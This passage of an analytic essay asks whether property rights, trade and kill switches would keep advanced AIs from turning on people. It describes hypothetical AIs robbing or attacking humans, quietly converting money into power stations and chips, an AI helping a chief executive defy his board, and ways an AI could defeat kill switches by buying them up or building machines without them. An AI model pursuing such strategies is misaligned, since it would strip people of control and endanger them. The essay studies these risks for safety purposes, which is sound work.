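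Filan also worries that one theft could start a chain reaction. Suppose each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of robbing people, even though it would be a mistake. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one does it is about 39 per cent. If one does, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another to prevent this. Having many AIs makes a joint attack harder to organise, but it also means more of them have to behave well.

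People have not been careful to set a good example. Filan notes that they kill pigs without worrying that AIs might one day treat people the same way. Assadi thinks this is partly because most people have never considered the possibility, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming.

### If peace depends on human labour

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue. Their argument, unlike Assadi's, works only if AIs want something people can provide.

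The argument starts with a game in which people and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or leave it alone. If both attack, each side gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack, even though both would be better off at peace.

A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it. Ordinary contracts might help, such as one in which an AI offers a vaccine in exchange for computing time, because a court could deal with a breach in the usual way. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each round of trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 rounds a peaceful trader has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack.

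They leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But discounting can make peace impossible. If future payments lose a fraction *d* of their value with each round, endless trade is worth 3 / *d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. With one round a day, an AI could discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year and still prefer trade. With one round a week, the limit is about 3 per cent.

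The risk that trade will end has the same effect as discounting. If trade takes place daily and doesn't otherwise lose value, an AI prefers peace only if it expects people to remain useful for more than about four and a half years on average. The payoffs are made up, so the exact figure means little, but an AI that expects human labour to be worthless soon has less to gain from keeping the peace. If everyone knew the date of the last trade, cooperation could unravel backwards from that date, as it did in the token experiments where players knew when the game would stop.

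Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails if people have nothing left to offer. AIs might buy people's land and computers, but only until they owned them all. After that, peace would depend on the value of human work.

Human work could remain valuable even if AIs were better at everything. Filan's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* discusses Salib's example of Alice, a tax lawyer who charges $2,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should hire Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $1,000. Similarly, an AI might pay people to sweep the floor around its computers so it could spend its time on something more valuable.

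But Filan and Salib both recognise that this doesn't guarantee people could live on their wages. In a discussion of *AI alignment through comparative advantage*, a commenter points out that an AI, unlike Alice, isn't limited to a fixed amount of work. It could turn a sweeper's house and electricity supply into more computing power, and use some of that power to run a robot that sweeps.

Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest while AIs still need human workers, and Assadi's is meant to apply afterwards. If AIs stopped needing people before they owned much property, neither argument would offer much protection.

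### Will shares still count?

An essay on the blog No Set Gauge predicts that wealth will matter more than ever once AI can do every job. It argues that nobody could get rich by working or starting a company, because AIs would do both better. Everyone would also have equally good AI advice on investing, so everyone's savings would grow at the same rate, and someone with $1 billion would always have a thousand times as much as someone with $1 million. Governments would have less reason to share the wealth, since they would no longer need educated and willing workers. Scott Alexander summarises and answers this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*.

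Money would also buy more than it does now. A rich company today may be unable to hire the few people who are brilliant at a job, or to make them care about it. If the best worker were an AI, the company could pay for another thousand copies. This would make money a more convincing example of instrumental convergence than it is today, as long as owners could still enforce their claims.

Sceptics doubt that people could rely on their shares once AI does most of the work. A share gives its owner power over a company only if the people and machines that run the company act on it. If a board voted to dismiss a chief executive whose AI obeyed only him, he could refuse to leave and the AI could help him. An AI that obeyed nobody would have even less reason to respect the record of who owns the shares. It might also acquire shares legally, by persuading people to sign contracts that give them away.

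Alexander thinks it more likely that somebody will keep AIs under control. Companies and governments each want AIs that obey them. If several of both had powerful AIs, there might be no coalition strong enough to overthrow the state, much as there is none today. Property would survive, but voters might then tax the richest owners until their fortunes shrank. He finds this outcome fairly likely.

Seizing control from inside a company would currently take the help of many employees, any of whom could refuse or alert the authorities. This protection weakens as machines take over the work, just as it would if machines replaced the guards on whom Hume's sultan depends.

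*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares ways of sharing the wealth by how much control each gives ordinary people. With a basic income, citizens get cash and depend on the state to keep paying. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares on their behalf. Citizens could also own shares directly. They would have the most control if each citizen owned particular machines and had a "kill switch" that could shut them down or destroy them.

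The kill switch would make up for workers' possible loss of the power to stop production by going on strike. People living on dividends can't stop production unless they control the machines. A citizen with a switch wouldn't have to ask a court to enforce a claim. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that installing such devices in critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous.

They also argue that the weaker arrangements might last. Rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Taxpayers keep contributing partly because the state, funded by other taxpayers, would punish them if they stopped. But rich countries also support the elderly because elderly people vote, and because most workers have elderly relatives and expect to grow old themselves. AIs might have only a version of the last reason, Assadi's fear of obsolescence.

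A kill switch has limits too. An AI could offer to buy the switches from their owners one at a time, unless the law stopped people from selling them. It could also build new machines without switches, and the existing switches would then protect people only for as long as the AI still needed the old machines.

### Spending the money before it fails

An agent that expects people to stop accepting its money can keep earning it and spend it on machines, energy and allies while they still accept it. The housemate with 95 counters loses little from the others switching to matchsticks if the counters have already been spent on a generator, the washing machine and a winter's supply of food.

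Spending can also postpone the switch. In the hoarding example from the search models, trade suffered because one person kept most of the coins out of circulation. An agent that spends its money on machines as fast as it earns it returns the coins to other people. It may never hold more than a small share of the currency, even as it comes to own most of the power stations. So even if people would abandon a currency once one agent held too much of it, that only weakly limits how much the agent can acquire.

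An agent that buys quickly drives up prices, and a government that becomes suspicious can freeze its money. Sellers may also refuse to sell anything whose loss would make them dependent on the agent. Paid allies are less reliable than machines, since they may leave when the pay is worthless. They are more likely to stay if the agent controls the electricity or food supply.

Alexander similarly suggests that a chip designer such as Nvidia might be a good investment early on, but that investors should at some point switch to physical capital because AIs could eventually do the company's intellectual work. He also thinks superintelligent AIs would probably invent a better cryptocurrency than Bitcoin, which could leave Bitcoin's owners with something nobody wanted.

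Full conversion would be very difficult for an AI in 2026. Salib and Goldstein point out that people own all the computers, that AIs can't make enforceable contracts, and that an AI's owner may take anything it earns. To keep property, an AI would need a person or company to hold it on the AI's behalf, and that holder could take it.

The physical obstacles are just as serious. The most advanced chips come mainly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which use lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Both companies rely on many specialised suppliers. Data centres need a steady supply of electricity, and people still do most of the work of building and repairing them. An AI with plenty of money could buy many of these things, but it couldn't yet make them all without human help.

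If suppliers refused to deal with such an AI, some refusals would hurt it much sooner than others:

| What suppliers withhold | When the AI would feel it | What it would need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Within days, when the backup fuel ran out | Its own power stations and fuel |
| Repairs | Within weeks or months | Capable robots and spare parts |
| New chips | Over several years | Chip factories, and factories for the machines inside them |

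An AI that could buy no more chips would still have 59 per cent of them after five years if a tenth of those remaining failed each year. Its most urgent need would therefore be its own supply of electricity, and it could use its remaining chips while it worked on making new ones. But competitors that could still buy chips would probably have overtaken it by then.

Giving AIs property rights would make conversion easier. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to acquire computing power through many small purchases instead of one violent seizure. Each purchase gives the AI another reason to keep the peace for now, but may also make it need people less later. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs with property would have something to lose, so the law could punish them for dangerous behaviour, including building up too much power. Salib told Filan that an AI's right to own property might depend on whether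 it obeys rules that slow AI progress. Such rules would work only while courts could still take something from the AI that it couldn't easily replace.

### One agent or many, fast or slow

Assadi and his critics agree that a single AI that can do everything for itself would have no other agents to reassure and no trade to lose. Largely because of this possibility, Assadi told Filan that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction might be 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs had property rights. He guessed that the risk might be twice as high without them.

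They disagree more about whether many AIs would behave as separate agents. Assadi expects them to have trouble trusting one another, because each could hide what it knows or break its promises later. Showing one another their code might not solve this, since neural networks are hard to understand even when their internals are visible. They could jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one side might secretly give it a weakness. Copies of a single AI that shared one goal would have far fewer of these problems, so a thousand copies with separate bank accounts could still be one dominant holder.

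The speed of AI progress matters because it affects whether AIs become part of the existing economy before they are strong enough to replace it. Assadi used a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AIs do the research and *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next enough for progress to accelerate. Assadi thought there was about an even chance that *r* had been above 1 in recent years. But he put the chance of a software explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent, because AIs would have to work with a fixed supply of chips and produce all their own new data.

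He made that estimate by January 2026. He also expected a long period of cooperation because AIs were brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, such as booking a flight. AIs have become much more capable since then, so his examples now give less reason to expect a long transition.

A slow transition would help people by giving AIs time to build up savings, sign contracts and come to rely on the courts. It could also hurt people, because AIs would have time to buy power stations and chip factories without alarming anyone. Assadi emphasises the first effect, while people who doubt that property will survive have more reason to worry about the second.

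Both sides could ask how long an AI's machines would keep running if everyone else stopped selling to it. As long as they would last only a few days, the AI needs other people to keep accepting its money. If they could run indefinitely, Olson's and Salib and Goldstein's reasons for restraint would no longer apply, and people would have to rely on the AI's own goals or its fear of other AIs.
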